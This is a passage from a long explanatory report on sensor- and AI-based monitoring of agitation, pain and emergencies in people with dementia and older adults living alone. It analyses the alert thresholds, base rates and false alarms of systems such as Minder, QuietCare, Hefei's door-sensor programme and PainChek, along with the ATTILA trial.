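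|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agitated weeks | 21 | 20 | 6 | 47 |
| Calm weeks | 3 | 20 | 30 | 53 |

Excluding amber weeks, sensitivity is 78% (21 of 27 agitated weeks) and specificity is 91% (30 of 33 calm weeks). If staff ignore amber weeks, they catch 21 of all 47 agitated weeks, or 45%. If they phone about amber weeks as well, they catch 87% but phone about 23 of all 53 calm weeks, which lowers specificity to 57%.

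An amber category is still a good idea if it leads to a response. It could serve as the middle range in the LookOut calculation, where the system asks before anyone acts, and a daytime phone call is a fairly gentle way to ask. Bafaloukou and colleagues describe red as the group for urgent alerts but don't say what staff should do about amber.

According to the paper, staff currently contact every household each week, but with the tool they could contact only those with an alert. That would spare many families a routine call. It would also make a missed case more serious, because a family whose bad week is rated green would lose its call.

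### How many alerts would be right

The share of correct alerts again depends on the base rate. The table applies the two-way sensitivity and specificity to 100 households in one week, rounding to whole households.

| Households with agitation | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 34 | 13 | 13 | 72% |
| 20 | 14 | 20 | 6 | 42% |
| 10 | 7 | 22 | 3 | 24% |

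The first row matches the team's reported precision of 72%. In the last row, staff would make 29 calls and find agitation in seven households.

The realistic row depends on who joins and how long each period is. Palermo, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *TIHM*, a paper on data from an earlier project by much of the same team, that fewer than 10% of their training samples showed agitation. But each sample covered a day, and they excluded people whose agitation was unstable, so the weekly figure for a group like Minder's is probably higher. The limit of 15% to 25% on red weeks came from how often carers reported agitation, so the middle row is a reasonable guess. If it is right, more than half of the two-way alerts would be wrong.

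The three-colour version would do better, as long as amber weeks are excluded. If agitation occurred in 10% of the weeks marked red or green, about 47% of the red alerts would be correct.

### The value judgement in Youden's J

To choose the cut-offs, the team maximised a standard measure called Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A useless test scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The formula has no term for harm but, like any rule for setting a threshold, it implies a view about harm. Let b be the base rate, M the harm of a missed case and F the harm of a false alarm. The average harm per week is:

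M × b × (1 − sensitivity) + F × (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)

Maximising J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. This produces the least harm only if the numbers in front of the two brackets are equal, so that M × b = F × (1 − b). Rearranged, that is:

M / F = (1 − b) / b

Maximising J gives a missed case nine times the weight of a false alarm when the base rate is 10%. The ratio rises to 99 at a base rate of 1% and falls to 1.1 at 47%, the rate in the team's labelled weeks. With a single cut-off and well-calibrated probabilities, maximising J means raising an alert whenever a week is more likely than average to include agitation.

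The nine-to-one ratio comes from how common agitation is, not from how much a missed week hurts the mother or a needless call bothers her daughter. If the team repeated the procedure in a calmer group of patients, the implied ratio would change even though nobody's values had. Nine to one may well be sensible, though, when a false alarm means a phone call in the afternoon.

J is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the base rate. But choosing a threshold for a service also requires estimates of the harm done by false alarms and missed cases.

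The team calculated J only on red and green weeks, which adds the assumption that an amber week should carry no penalty, whether the woman was calm or distressed. Bafaloukou and colleagues recognised that widening amber would reduce false alerts and raise sensitivity, so they required 15% to 25% of weeks to be red and at least 25% to be green. Up to 60% of weeks could still be amber.

The team set the range for red using a questionnaire that carers completed every three months, and kept the questionnaire separate from the weekly labels to avoid circular reasoning. Carers therefore influenced how many weeks would turn red, but the answers the team used were about how often agitation happened. The team does not describe asking carers or people with dementia how many needless calls they would accept to catch one more bad week.

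The harm ratio implied by the final cut-offs depends on whether the service phones about amber weeks. By LookOut's formula, phoning only about red weeks, at a cut-off of 78.14%, implies that a needless call is 3.6 times as bad as a missed week. Few families would agree with that. If the service also phones about amber weeks, the cut-off drops to 32.25%, which implies that a missed week is 2.1 times as bad as a needless call. The decision about whether to phone about amber weeks, which the paper leaves open, therefore matters more than the exact position of either cut-off.

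These ratios also assume that the probabilities are calibrated. The team reports good calibration, but that was in data where nearly half the weeks included agitation. If only 10% of weeks did, and the sensor readings were equally strong evidence, a week that the tool scored at 78% would have about a 31% chance of agitation.

### The systems that came before

Minder's agitation tool follows several years of work on false alarms. The Technology Integrated Health Management (TIHM) project put motion, door and pressure sensors in homes in Surrey, and participants measured their own blood pressure, temperature and other vital signs. A team of health professionals watched the data day and night. *Health management and pattern analysis of daily living activities* (Enshaeifar, Zoha and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's two main algorithms.

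One method detected unusual days. It treated each day as a chain of moves between patterns of activity around the house and calculated the chain's entropy rate, which is higher when the next move is harder to predict. A day counted as abnormal if its entropy rate fell outside a band around the person's usual level. The method flags irregular days whatever the cause, including a faulty sensor or a family visit.

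The other algorithm looked for agitation, irritation and aggression. The team first used a simple statistical threshold to flag outlying values, but it produced many false alarms. In one case, staff contacted a patient about heavy movement between the hall and living room and learned that there were guests. The researchers then separated sensors closely tied to the patient, such as those on the bed, chair and pillbox, from sensors in shared rooms, and combined both groups with the vital signs. For agitation, the combined version had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.70.

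Those figures come from 74 alerts that the system had already raised and clinicians had checked with carers, so they exclude any episode that never raised an alert. The recall of 0.70 is the share of confirmed alerts that the later algorithm recognised. The algorithm might catch a much smaller share of all agitation.

Palermo, Li and colleagues (2021) moved to six-hour periods in *Designing A Clinically Applicable Deep Recurrent Model to Identify Neuropsychiatric Symptoms*. Their model, the British one from 46 homes mentioned earlier, caught most agitation episodes, but only about a quarter of its alerts were correct. They said missed episodes were worse than false alarms because staff would look into an alert before anyone acted on it. They estimated that the false alarms would lead to about six needless calls a month.

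That estimate leaves out alerts that nobody had verified, which were 42% of those raised by the team's earlier methods. Staff sometimes couldn't reach the family, and sometimes chose not to call because the raw data looked normal and they didn't want to burden the participants. In effect, staff applied a second threshold after the computer's, and the published error rates don't include it.

The newer Minder tool produces fewer false alarms, but the gain is smaller than its 72% precision suggests. About 28% of the labelled entries in the 2021 study were agitated, compared with 47% in the 2025 study. At a base rate of 28%, the newer tool's precision would be about 53%. J is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the base rate, and it rose from about 0.32 to 0.47. Sensitivity fell from 80% to 71%, so some of the reduction in false alarms came with more missed cases. Even the comparison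 using J is rough, because one model classifies six hours of data and the other eight days.

In *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) reused TIHM data from 13 people to look for signs of delirium, a sudden state of confusion. They ran two algorithms, with thresholds set so that each would flag about 15% of days. The algorithms flagged 77 and 78 days, but agreement between them ranged from 0% to 40%, depending on the person. Nobody had diagnosed delirium in these participants, so there is no way to tell which algorithm was more accurate. Limiting the number of alerts, as the Minder team did with red weeks, controls the workload but doesn't ensure that the alerts are correct.

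### Warmer bathrooms and dimmer kitchens

The Minder tool also has sliders for room temperature and light, which clinicians can use to explore possible non-drug treatments. This is worthwhile because the antipsychotics doctors often prescribe for agitation can cause pneumonia and strokes.

The preprint shows the screen for one red week, with the message "There is a high risk that the patient was agitated the past week". When the researchers moved the slider for evening bathroom temperature from 18.8°C to 22°C, the estimated risk fell from 81% to 48% and the week turned amber. For another participant, they lowered the afternoon kitchen light level from 258 to 100 lux, and the estimated risk fell from 77% to 23%, changing the week from amber to green.

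The researchers changed one number and ran the model again, without actually warming a bathroom or dimming a light, so the result doesn't show how the person would respond. Bafaloukou and colleagues warn that the signs may accompany agitation without causing it. For example, bright light in the kitchen at night may mean that an agitated person is wandering about and switching lights on.

If that is what happens, following the sliders could do harm. Fitting dimmer bulbs would lower the score without calming the mother, and the tool would become more likely to miss her next bad week. Testing this would require a trial that changes the room and measures agitation independently of the tool. The team said in 2025 that it would next run a clinical study of such changes.

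### Agreeing to be monitored

Unlike TIHM, Minder admitted people who lacked the capacity to consent, which makes its data more useful for later stages of dementia. Staff assessed capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. If someone lacked it but was willing to take part, the team asked a consultee, who under English law advises researchers on what the person would want about joining a study. A personal consultee signed a declaration. If none was available, the team looked for a professional one, such as a key worker. Participants without capacity also needed a carer or study partner who had known them for at least six months and could come to assessments.

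This procedure covers joining the study but not the cut-offs. A consultee who is sure that a woman would have welcomed the sensors may not know whether she would want a nurse to ring her daughter at 32% or at 78%. The daughter might also be her mother's consultee, provide the weekly labels and answer the nurse's calls.

### MinderCare

The researchers are now testing a broader service called MinderCare with the NHS in London. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Prevention Enhancing Dementia Care Through Innovative Home Monitoring Initiative* (2025) announced it in July 2025. The trial will include 100 people and recruit until July 2027, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *MinderCare* (2025), which the team updated in July 2026. The trial has no results yet.

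The registry's examples of alerts are infection risk, disturbed sleep, changes in routine and night-time safety. They don't include agitation, but LifeArc, the charity that helps fund the work, lists it among the problems Minder could flag on its page *Keeping people with dementia healthier at home through smart technology*. There is no sign so far that the traffic-light tool is part of the service.

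Staff review the data every day, according to Digital Health's *Imperial trials at-home monitoring service for dementia patients* (2025). A monitoring team first rules out technical faults, then passes plausible alerts to clinicians, who decide whether to contact the person or the carer. According to the registry, MinderCare is not a real-time emergency service, so a family worried about emergencies at night still needs its own arrangements. The Minder researchers study night-time wandering separately. Serban, Horrocks and colleagues (2025) describe a rule-based algorithm for it in *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies*.

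MinderCare gives participants more say over how much they are monitored than its predecessors did. They can choose to have only the sleep mat, and staff reassess their capacity throughout the study. People without a study partner can also join, including those who live alone, whose distress others are least likely to notice without monitoring.

The trial will also measure much of what earlier papers left out, including the false-alert rate, the number of alerts per participant and the time from an alert to a clinician's action. It will count serious missed events "where identifiable", but some may go uncounted because a missed event raises no alert for staff to check. The main measure of benefit is the number of days people spend alive and out of hospital over a year, compared with similar patients found through health records. Because the researchers don't assign people to the service at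 random, families who accept sensors may differ from those in the comparison group in ways the records don't show. A symptom questionnaire every six months will provide some evidence about agitation, but it is too infrequent to show whether any particular phone call helped.

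## QuietCare and Hefei: alarms for people living alone

Minder's staff would ring a family some days after a bad week began, which is too slow for someone who lives alone and has collapsed in the bathroom. Many systems for people living alone therefore look for a sudden break in routine, such as a morning when nobody comes out of the bedroom. Berridge, Chan and Choi (2019), in *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values*, describe such sensors as the most widespread technology for helping older people stay in their own homes. The sensors flag stillness as a possible sign of trouble, without estimating what anyone is feeling, and a person then has to find out whether anything is wrong.

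### How QuietCare raised an alarm

Berridge studied an American system called QuietCare in six subsidised apartment buildings for older people on low incomes. The non-profit landlord had offered it for six years, at $5 to $15 a month. Each apartment had sensors on the front, bedroom and bathroom doors and the refrigerator, and another for room temperature. Family members and social workers could look up changes in the resident's usual movements.

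Some events triggered an alert straight away, including no movement through the bedroom door in the morning, too long a stay in the bathroom, and no movement anywhere in the home for a set period. A call-centre operator then rang the resident. If she didn't answer, the operator tried her family and, if nobody picked up, sometimes sent an ambulance crew.

QuietCare therefore asked before it acted, as LookOut did in its middle range. But a resident who was out would fail to answer, just like one lying on the bathroom floor. A false alert sent a crew to one Korean-speaking woman's apartment while she was out, and they broke down her door. The building's superintendent told her to pay for it, and she didn't speak enough English to argue. She stopped using the system, and was still visibly upset when she described it two years later.

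Even the phone call could frighten people. The operators always began in English and brought in an interpreter only after someone had answered, apparently to save time and the expense of an interpreter when nobody was home. A Russian-speaking social worker said that the English voice scared residents, including some who had lived in the country for 20 years. A Chinese-speaking colleague taught her clients to shout "Chinese" at the operator, but one resident said that under stress "you forget everything". For these residents, a question did more harm and produced less information than a designer would probably assume.

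### Changing a routine to avoid a call

Berridge interviewed 20 residents, none of whom had cognitive impairment. Fifteen were using QuietCare and five had given it up. Some had changed their habits to avoid setting it off. One woman stopped sleeping in her recliner because she feared the system would register this as inactivity. Others hurried in the bathroom for fear of staying too long.

This is a concrete example of surveillance burden. On a night when the woman stays out of her recliner and no alert goes off, the system appears to have worked perfectly. The changed behaviour also affects the data. If someone always rushes in the bathroom, the software learns that short visits are normal for her. Hurrying could also make a fall more likely.

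*The Impact of Behavioral Monitoring Technology*, which describes the principles behind an early home-monitoring system, includes a requirement that people should not have to change their normal behaviour. Sensors that need no button or wristband meet this requirement in a narrow sense, but people who know that a long bath may lead to a phone call have a reason to take shorter baths. *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring*, a 2018 policy analysis, cites a warning that people who "normalize" their behaviour under monitoring lose some of their freedom to be unconventional. It also cites gerontologists who compare monitoring to life in an institution, where departing from routine prompts staff to intervene.

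Other residents set off alerts on purpose because they were lonely and wanted to talk to the operator. Berridge's dissertation, *Decision Making and Use of Remote Monitoring Technology*, calls such behavior creative "misuse". Loneliness is a form of distress and a conversation is a reasonable response to it, so these may have been among the few QuietCare calls that helped with how a resident felt. An engineer would still count them as false alarms, since nobody had fallen.

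Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these habits were. PRA Health Sciences, a later owner of QuietCare, said that Berridge had studied an old version and that the company now installed the system only in assisted living facilities, where alerts go to staff on site. Residents there shouldn't have to worry about disturbing their children, but they still have the same reason to hurry in the bathroom.

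Removing that reason would mean letting residents decide when the sensors count. Berridge examines how residents talked about privacy in *Breathing Room in Monitored Space*. Her dissertation distinguishes privacy of information, which concerns who sees the data, from personal privacy, which includes having some room to oneself. Encrypting the bathroom data would protect privacy of information but wouldn't help a woman who feels she is on a timer. In *Are we ready for artificial intelligence health monitoring in elder care?*, Ho (2020) notes that many monitoring systems are hard to customise, and that people who want some control back may trick them or stop using them.

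### Why residents declined or left

At the time of the study, 23 residents had QuietCare. Eight others had given it up in the previous 12 months, about a quarter of those who had used it during that time.

None of the more than 200 Russian-born residents accepted it. Most already had a pendant alarm through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and their social workers said the residents wanted hands-on help. One social worker recalled them asking, "Why should I depend on a piece of plastic for my life?" One resident was angry that a neighbour who needed a home aide had been offered sensors instead.

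Residents born in China and Korea gave up the system at the highest rate. False alarms interrupted their children at work or sent them on long drives to check, and the residents were ashamed of being a burden. According to the social workers, the children didn't complain, but the parents begged to have the sensors taken out. In the earlier example of the woman in the hall, a false alarm hurt only the daughter, who lost sleep. Here false alarms also hurt the residents, so a threshold set by counting only the relatives' inconvenience will be too low.

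Some of these residents also disagreed about what counts as a missed case. They told interviewers, "When the time comes, I am ready", and didn't want emergency treatment to prolong a severely impaired life. For someone who firmly holds that view, a faster ambulance may be worth little or even be unwelcome. A system that sets the same limits for every resident can't account for these differences.

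Residents could choose whether to join, but the choice wasn't very free. The dissertation describes supervisors pressing social workers to sign people up, and social workers pressing residents in turn. One social worker said that Asian residents accepted QuietCare because she had promoted it and they didn't want to give her a hard time. Staff also avoided the words "monitor" and "watching", which they knew would put people off. These residents were adults with full capacity, yet some agreed in order to please a person they depended on, after hearing a description that left out the monitoring. Adult children can add to the pressure. Ho cites a study in which they liked such technology more than their parents did.

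Berridge and colleagues warn against generalising about cultures from so few people, and much of their evidence on cultural differences came from social workers rather than residents. Social workers also reported that US-born residents who joined had often fallen before and sincerely hoped QuietCare would help.

Patel and Gunnarsson (2012), in *A Passive Monitoring System in Assisted Living Facilities*, offer some support for that hope. They compared a facility that used QuietCare with a similar one that didn't over 12 months, and found significantly fewer falls per week in the facility that used it. However, QuietCare was a GE Healthcare product, and Patel worked for the company. The study also compared only two facilities, so any other difference between them could explain the result.

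### Hefei's 24-hour rule

Luyang District in Hefei, a city in eastern China, has a simpler system. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a government-funded programme launched in 2025. It has put devices such as door sensors and smoke detectors in the homes of more than 600 people who live alone, most of them 80 or older. If a door sensor registers no activity for over 24 hours, a community worker gets a phone alert. Family members, community workers and community officials form three tiers of response.

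The programme generates about a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per home every 50 days. Zhao Fei, the local official who described the programme, said inspections alone could hardly find these risks. This is plausible because a dozen follow-ups take far less work than 600 daily visits. Xinhua doesn't report how many alerts turned out to be emergencies, how many emergencies the sensors missed, or how residents gave consent.

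Suppose, for illustration, that one resident in 20 has an emergency each year that sets off an alert. That would mean 30 emergencies in 600 homes, against about 4,400 alerts, so more than 99% of the alerts would be false. By LookOut's formula, following up every alert would still be worthwhile if leaving an emergency undiscovered were at least 145 times as bad as a needless check. Most people would accept that ratio for a phone call or a knock at the door, but it is harder to accept if the check ends with a broken door, as it did for the Korean woman.

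The rule's threshold is a number of hours, used as a proxy for probability, because the longer the door stays shut, the more likely it is that something is wrong. If a woman gets home at six in the evening and falls at seven, the alert won't come until six the next evening, 23 hours after the fall. Cutting the limit to 12 hours would bring help sooner but also flag everyone who comes home at six and stays in until after six the next morning, which is an ordinary night for most people.

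A 24-hour limit still causes plenty of false alarms. The door may stay shut all day because the person is at home with a cold or away staying with a son. Sleeping late wouldn't normally trigger Hefei's rule, but it could trigger QuietCare's check on the bedroom door.

The rule also misses any distress that doesn't change a person's routine. A widow may cry every evening but still go to the market every morning. Her door opens and closes on schedule, so the system doesn't raise an alarm. Changing the limit to 20 or 30 hours wouldn't help, because the sensor records the same thing on her good days and her bad ones.

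Learning each person's habits solves only part of this. *A Multiple Stakeholder Perspective on the Drivers and Barriers* describes a system in the Dutch city of Breda that uses motion sensors to learn a resident's usual pattern in two weeks. Such a system could detect by noon that someone hasn't been to the kitchen. But if those two weeks came just after her husband's death, it would treat her behaviour while grieving as normal. Depression also often develops gradually, and according to eWeek's *Wireless Sensors Aim to Help Seniors Live Independently*, QuietCare's alarm responded only to drastic changes in behaviour.

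### The screening robot

A community centre in another part of Hefei, the high-tech zone, has a robot that does try to infer how people feel. Xinhua reports that it uses cameras and AI models to analyse facial expressions, eye features and small body movements, combines these with physiological signals, and produces a report on the person's mental state.

Xinhua gives no evidence that the robot is accurate, such as error rates or a comparison with a clinical interview. It also doesn't say what result counts as worrying, who reads the report or what they do next. The link between faces and feelings is weak, so only a test on older people like those who visit the centre could show whether the robot works.

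Even a fairly accurate robot would produce many wrong results. Suppose 10% of visitors are depressed and the robot has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. It would flag 26 of every 100 visitors, and eight of those 26 would be depressed. That could be acceptable if a kind and competent person then talked to all 26. The obvious alternative is the pair of standard questions about low mood and loss of interest, which take a minute and need no camera. A fair trial would give visitors both and compare each with a clinician's assessment.

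### What the ATTILA trial found

ATTILA, an English trial, is the largest randomised test of whether home technology of this kind helps people with dementia. Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021) report it in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*. Telecare means alarms and sensors connected to a service that responds.

Between 2013 and 2016, the researchers recruited 495 people with dementia or similar cognitive difficulties in 11 local authority areas. The participants' average age was 81. A health or social care professional assessed what technology each person needed, and participants were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 248 could have everything the assessment recommended, including reminders, safety devices and a response service. The other 247 could have only basic devices, which *The impact of assistive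 technology on burden and psychological well‐being* lists as an unmonitored smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, a key safe and a pendant alarm. The researchers planned to follow participants for two years.

The trial mainly tested whether the full package kept people out of care homes for longer. It compared the rates at which the two groups moved into care using a hazard ratio, where a value below 1 favours the full package. The unadjusted ratio was 0.75, but by chance the people with the full package had started out more able to manage daily activities. After adjusting for that, Howard and colleagues got 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.12.

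The trial therefore found no significant benefit, but it didn't rule one out. The interval is compatible with anything from a 37% lower rate of entering care to a 12% higher one. The researchers planned the trial to detect a large effect, a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of people entering care, so they could easily have missed a modest one.

Some of the smaller results bear more directly on alerts:

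| Number of people who | Full package | Basic devices |
|---|---|---|
| Entered care because they couldn't manage daily activities | 14 | 29 |
| Entered care because of wandering | 5 | 13 |
| Entered care because of safety concerns | 12 | 4 |
| Had a serious behaviour-related incident | 5 | 16 |

Howard and colleagues suggest that the technology may have made people more aware of dangers at home, and so shortened the time some participants lived independently. If so, an alert can do harm even when it is correct. A daughter who learns that her mother went out at four in the morning may decide that her mother can't live alone any more, even if she had been doing it safely for months. But 12 people against four is weak evidence, and this is only one possible explanation.

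The drop in behaviour-related incidents is encouraging, and it is the trial's closest result to one about agitation. But it was one of 11 categories of serious incident. If the technology had no effect and the categories were independent, there would still be about a 10% chance of a difference this strong in at least one of them. Participants and assessors also knew who had which devices.

People with the full package rated their own quality of life lower. The difference over two years was 0.105 quality-adjusted life years, or about 38 days in full health. Ratings by others on the participants' behalf showed no significant difference. The devices may have bothered people in ways their carers didn't notice, and interviews during the trial showed that some people found the technology disruptive. However, many self-ratings were missing, and the change from each group's starting point did not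 differ significantly, so Howard and colleagues advise caution.

Staff often recommended devices that didn't match the needs they had recorded, which may have hidden the benefits of well-chosen equipment. Howard and colleagues argue that this is how English councils provide such technology in practice, so the trial is a fair test of the service people get, though not of the best possible service.

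ATTILA doesn't establish whether monitoring for distress works. It tested mixed packages of devices, didn't separate the effect of alerts from that of reminders, and didn't measure whether anyone noticed distress sooner. Nearly half the participants had a carer living with them, so its results may not hold for people who live alone. Because the comparison group could have pendant and smoke alarms, it also doesn't show what happens to people with no alarm.

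More recent evidence hasn't filled the gap. *Adopting and Embedding Home Sensors in Social Care* (2025), a study of three English local authorities, describes the existing evidence on activity sensors as limited to feasibility pilots. The staff, users and carers interviewed for the study thought the sensors improved independence and safety and reassured families. Reassurance matters to relatives who live far away, but they can feel it even when the person living alone is distressed.

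## PainChek and agitation sensors: alerts that care staff must answer

When a resident of a care home or dementia unit becomes distressed, staff are already in the building but are usually busy with other residents. PainChek, a phone app from an Australian company of the same name, scores a resident's pain when a staff member starts an assessment, so pain can go unnoticed if nobody starts one. Agitation sensors run continuously, and their developers want them to summon staff, who may get more alerts than they can answer.

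### A pain score from a face and a checklist

A PainChek assessment starts with a three-second scan of the resident's face. Software looks for nine small muscle movements associated with pain, such as tightened eyelids or a wrinkled nose. The carer then completes a checklist of 33 other signs, and the app adds one point for each sign present. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional* (Hoti, Vahia and colleagues, 2026) lists nine signs for voice, seven each for movement and behaviour, four for activity and six for the body. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 or more severe pain.

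The face contributes at most nine points, so it cannot produce a result above mild pain on its own. Most of the score depends on what the carer notices and ticks. This is sensible because faces are a weak guide to feelings, but it makes the app less objective than its use of AI suggests.

Many of the signs on the checklist are also signs of agitation. If the woman pacing the hall were also distressed, confused, restless, crying, sleeping badly and resisting care, she would score seven, which the app classes as mild pain, even if her face showed no pain. But she might be terrified rather than in pain. PainChek's checklist can't distinguish distress from pain, a problem that *Care professionals' perceptions of the use of PainChek®* (Nyangu, Dunham and colleagues, 2025) attributes to older observational scales.

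Hoti and colleagues analysed 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 residents, mostly in Australia. When staff had ticked "distressed", the odds of a moderate or severe pain score were 12 times as high. The team acknowledges that this is partly because the tick itself adds a point to the score. Pacing also adds a point, but it had no association with high pain after the analysis adjusted for the other signs. This suggests that pacing alone is a poor reason to give someone a painkiller. One author works for PainChek, which supplied the data.

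### How reliable the score is

PainChek's main American test took place in five nursing homes and analysed 103 residents with moderate to severe dementia. One rater used the app while another independently used the Abbey Pain Scale, an observational scale that staff fill in by hand. The company reports the results in PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, a support page that also covers the study:

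| Pain level | Agreement with the Abbey scale | Same level on a repeat PainChek assessment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 82% |
| Mild | 69.1% | 56% |
| Moderate | 75% | 53% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 25% |

The result for mild pain missed its target because the lower end of its 95% confidence interval had to exceed 73% but was 62%. For moderate and severe pain, only the agreement rate had to exceed 73%, and both rates did. The lower ends of their intervals were about 65% and 67%, so both would have failed the test the company applied to mild pain.

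The repeat assessments are a bigger concern for a nurse deciding on treatment. Only a quarter of the residents the app first rated as in severe pain got the same rating again. Few residents had severe pain, so that figure is very uncertain, and PainChek warns users about this. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports a predictive value of 38% for a severe result and 76% for a result of no pain, so about a quarter of the app's "no pain" results conflicted with the Abbey rating.

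The Abbey scale may not deserve to be the standard, so PainChek may be right when the two disagree. PainChek's numerical scores were more consistent on retesting than the Abbey's, and *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found only limited evidence for the Abbey scale overall.

A British hospital study shows how much a pain scale's results depend on its cut-off. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested 63 people with dementia on London wards. At rest, PainChek indicated pain in 14% of ratings, while the Abbey scale indicated pain in 43% of patients and a third scale, PAINAD, in 40%. PainChek and Abbey scores correlated strongly, at 0.76, so much of the gap probably comes from the scales' different cut-offs. Sampson and colleagues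 conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable. Their correlations support that conclusion for the score, but they can't show that seven points is the right cut-off for pain.

Regulators have approved the app as an aid to judgement. The American regulator, the FDA (2025), allowed it onto the market as a prescription device for trained staff assessing non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. The FDA specified that the app is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool and listed two health risks: a falsely high score can lead to the wrong treatment, and a falsely low one to untreated pain. In Australia, the TGA's *Approval under section 42DF for use of restricted representations by PainChek Ltd* (2025) permits a broader advertising claim, which covers carers as well as professionals and settings beyond care homes. PainChek says the app also meets the rules in the United Kingdom,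 the European Union, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore and Malaysia.

### Whether PainChek changes treatment

Most of the evidence that PainChek changes treatment comes from care providers and the company. Orchard Care Homes, an English chain, adopted the app because it suspected that staff were giving antipsychotics to residents who were actually in pain. In a case study published by England's care regulator, the CQC, Orchard reports more pain relief and a 10% fall in antipsychotic use across its 23 homes. The CQC says publication is not an endorsement. On its website, PainChek reports a 33% fall at Orchard. The two figures may cover different periods or homes, and neither account includes a comparison group.

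Using the app can also lead to less treatment. CQC's *Implementing a pain assessment tool* describes a resident on regular painkillers whose PainChek assessment showed no pain. The doctor switched the painkillers to "as required", and the resident reportedly stayed pain-free. The follow-up matters because a low score during treatment might only mean that the painkillers are working.

Homes that adopt PainChek usually train their staff and start checking for pain more often, so the improvement may have little to do with the software. *Nurse‐Led Telephonic Care Following Emergency Department Visits for Persons Living With Dementia* describes an earlier American home-care trial in 332 people that didn't rely on an AI pain score. In the group whose nurses followed the programme, the odds of recognising pain were 2.6 times as high as in the comparison group, the odds of painkiller use doubled,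 and the odds of antipsychotic use roughly halved. To show what the app adds, a trial would have to compare it with a paper scale that staff used just as often.

Staff seem to like PainChek but have some reservations. Nyangu and colleagues surveyed 28 Scottish care workers. Of these, 82% considered PainChek effective, and about a third agreed that it had problems that could affect care. NIHR ARC East of England's *Evaluation of PainChek and Robopets in Bedfordshire, Luton, and Milton Keynes* found mixed uptake in a publicly funded programme and doubts about whether providers would keep the technology after the funding ended.

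### Predicting agitation by the shift in Toronto

Staff have to suspect pain before they open PainChek. Khan, Sooriyakumaran and colleagues in Toronto tried to detect agitation without that step. For *Tracking agitation in people living with dementia in a care environment* (2021), they put wristbands on 20 patients in a specialised dementia unit between 2017 and 2019. The wristbands measured movement, pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature. The team collected 600 days of data and trained models to identify which eight-hour nursing shifts included agitation, as 140 of the 693 did.

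The best first model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.717. The curve plots the share of agitated shifts the model catches against the share of calm shifts it wrongly flags, across every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen agitated shift higher than a randomly chosen calm one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

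Khan and colleagues raised the AUC to 0.779 by using only shorter recordings. They suggest that a brief episode is easier to detect in four hours of data than in eight, which makes sense. But they tried many length limits and several models, so the best result is probably partly luck. They also don't say whether they kept each patient's shifts together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so the models may have been tested on patients whose data was also used in training.

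To estimate how many alerts a ward would get, suppose the scores for agitated and calm shifts follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.779, a threshold that catches 80% of agitated shifts would also flag about 40% of calm ones. A stricter threshold that catches half the agitated shifts would flag about 14% of calm ones.

In some of its models, the team penalised a missed agitated shift about four times as heavily as a false alarm. This ratio came from how common agitation was in the data, as did the ratio behind Minder's cut-offs.

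### What the nurses didn't see

The nurses on the unit filled in an agitation scale at the end of each shift. About 15% of the scores were missing, and many shifts with agitation in the notes had low scores. Khan and colleagues therefore relied on the detailed nursing notes and checked the episodes recorded in them against video from the common areas. But a shift counted as calm if the chart didn't mention agitation, even if a patient had been crying alone in a bedroom.

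As with Minder's weekly phone calls, gaps in the labels can make a good sensor look inaccurate. If nurses missed an episode in 10% of the 553 shifts labelled calm, a perfect sensor would flag those 55 shifts as well as the 140 in which they recorded one. The researchers would count all 55 as false alarms and measure the sensor's precision as 72%.

Staff took the wristbands off at bedtime to charge them, so the study has no night data and its results don't reflect any pacing overnight.

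### Cameras, wristbands and live alerts

A later Canadian study at Ontario Shores, a psychiatric hospital, aimed to alert staff during an episode of agitation. *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings* combined a wristband with cameras in the common areas. Software blurred faces and reduced each body to a moving stick figure to protect privacy. The team trained separate models on wristband data from each of the ten patients, and these were 90% to 99% accurate. The video models reached 95% accuracy.

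These figures are probably far too optimistic. Each patient contributed only 20 to 32 minutes of agitation and more than nine hours of calm, so a model that never raised an alert would be correct about 95% of the time. The researchers also split the data into training and test sets at random. Their video model used 30-second clips, each starting one second after the last, so a test clip could share 29 seconds with a training clip.

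The paper also reports signs of agitation at least six minutes before an episode, which could give a nurse time to arrive before the patient became frightened or violent. But the researchers marked those signs by hand after looking at the signals, already knowing when each episode had begun. A fair test would have the system make its predictions before anyone knew whether an episode would follow, and would count the false alarms.

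*Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia* (Farina, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 reports on systems intended for real-time use. The median report covered ten people, and none measured adoption. One system detected only 54% of the episodes that carers reported. In one home study, family carers received live notifications. Seven said these were no problem, but one found them irritating because they came too late.

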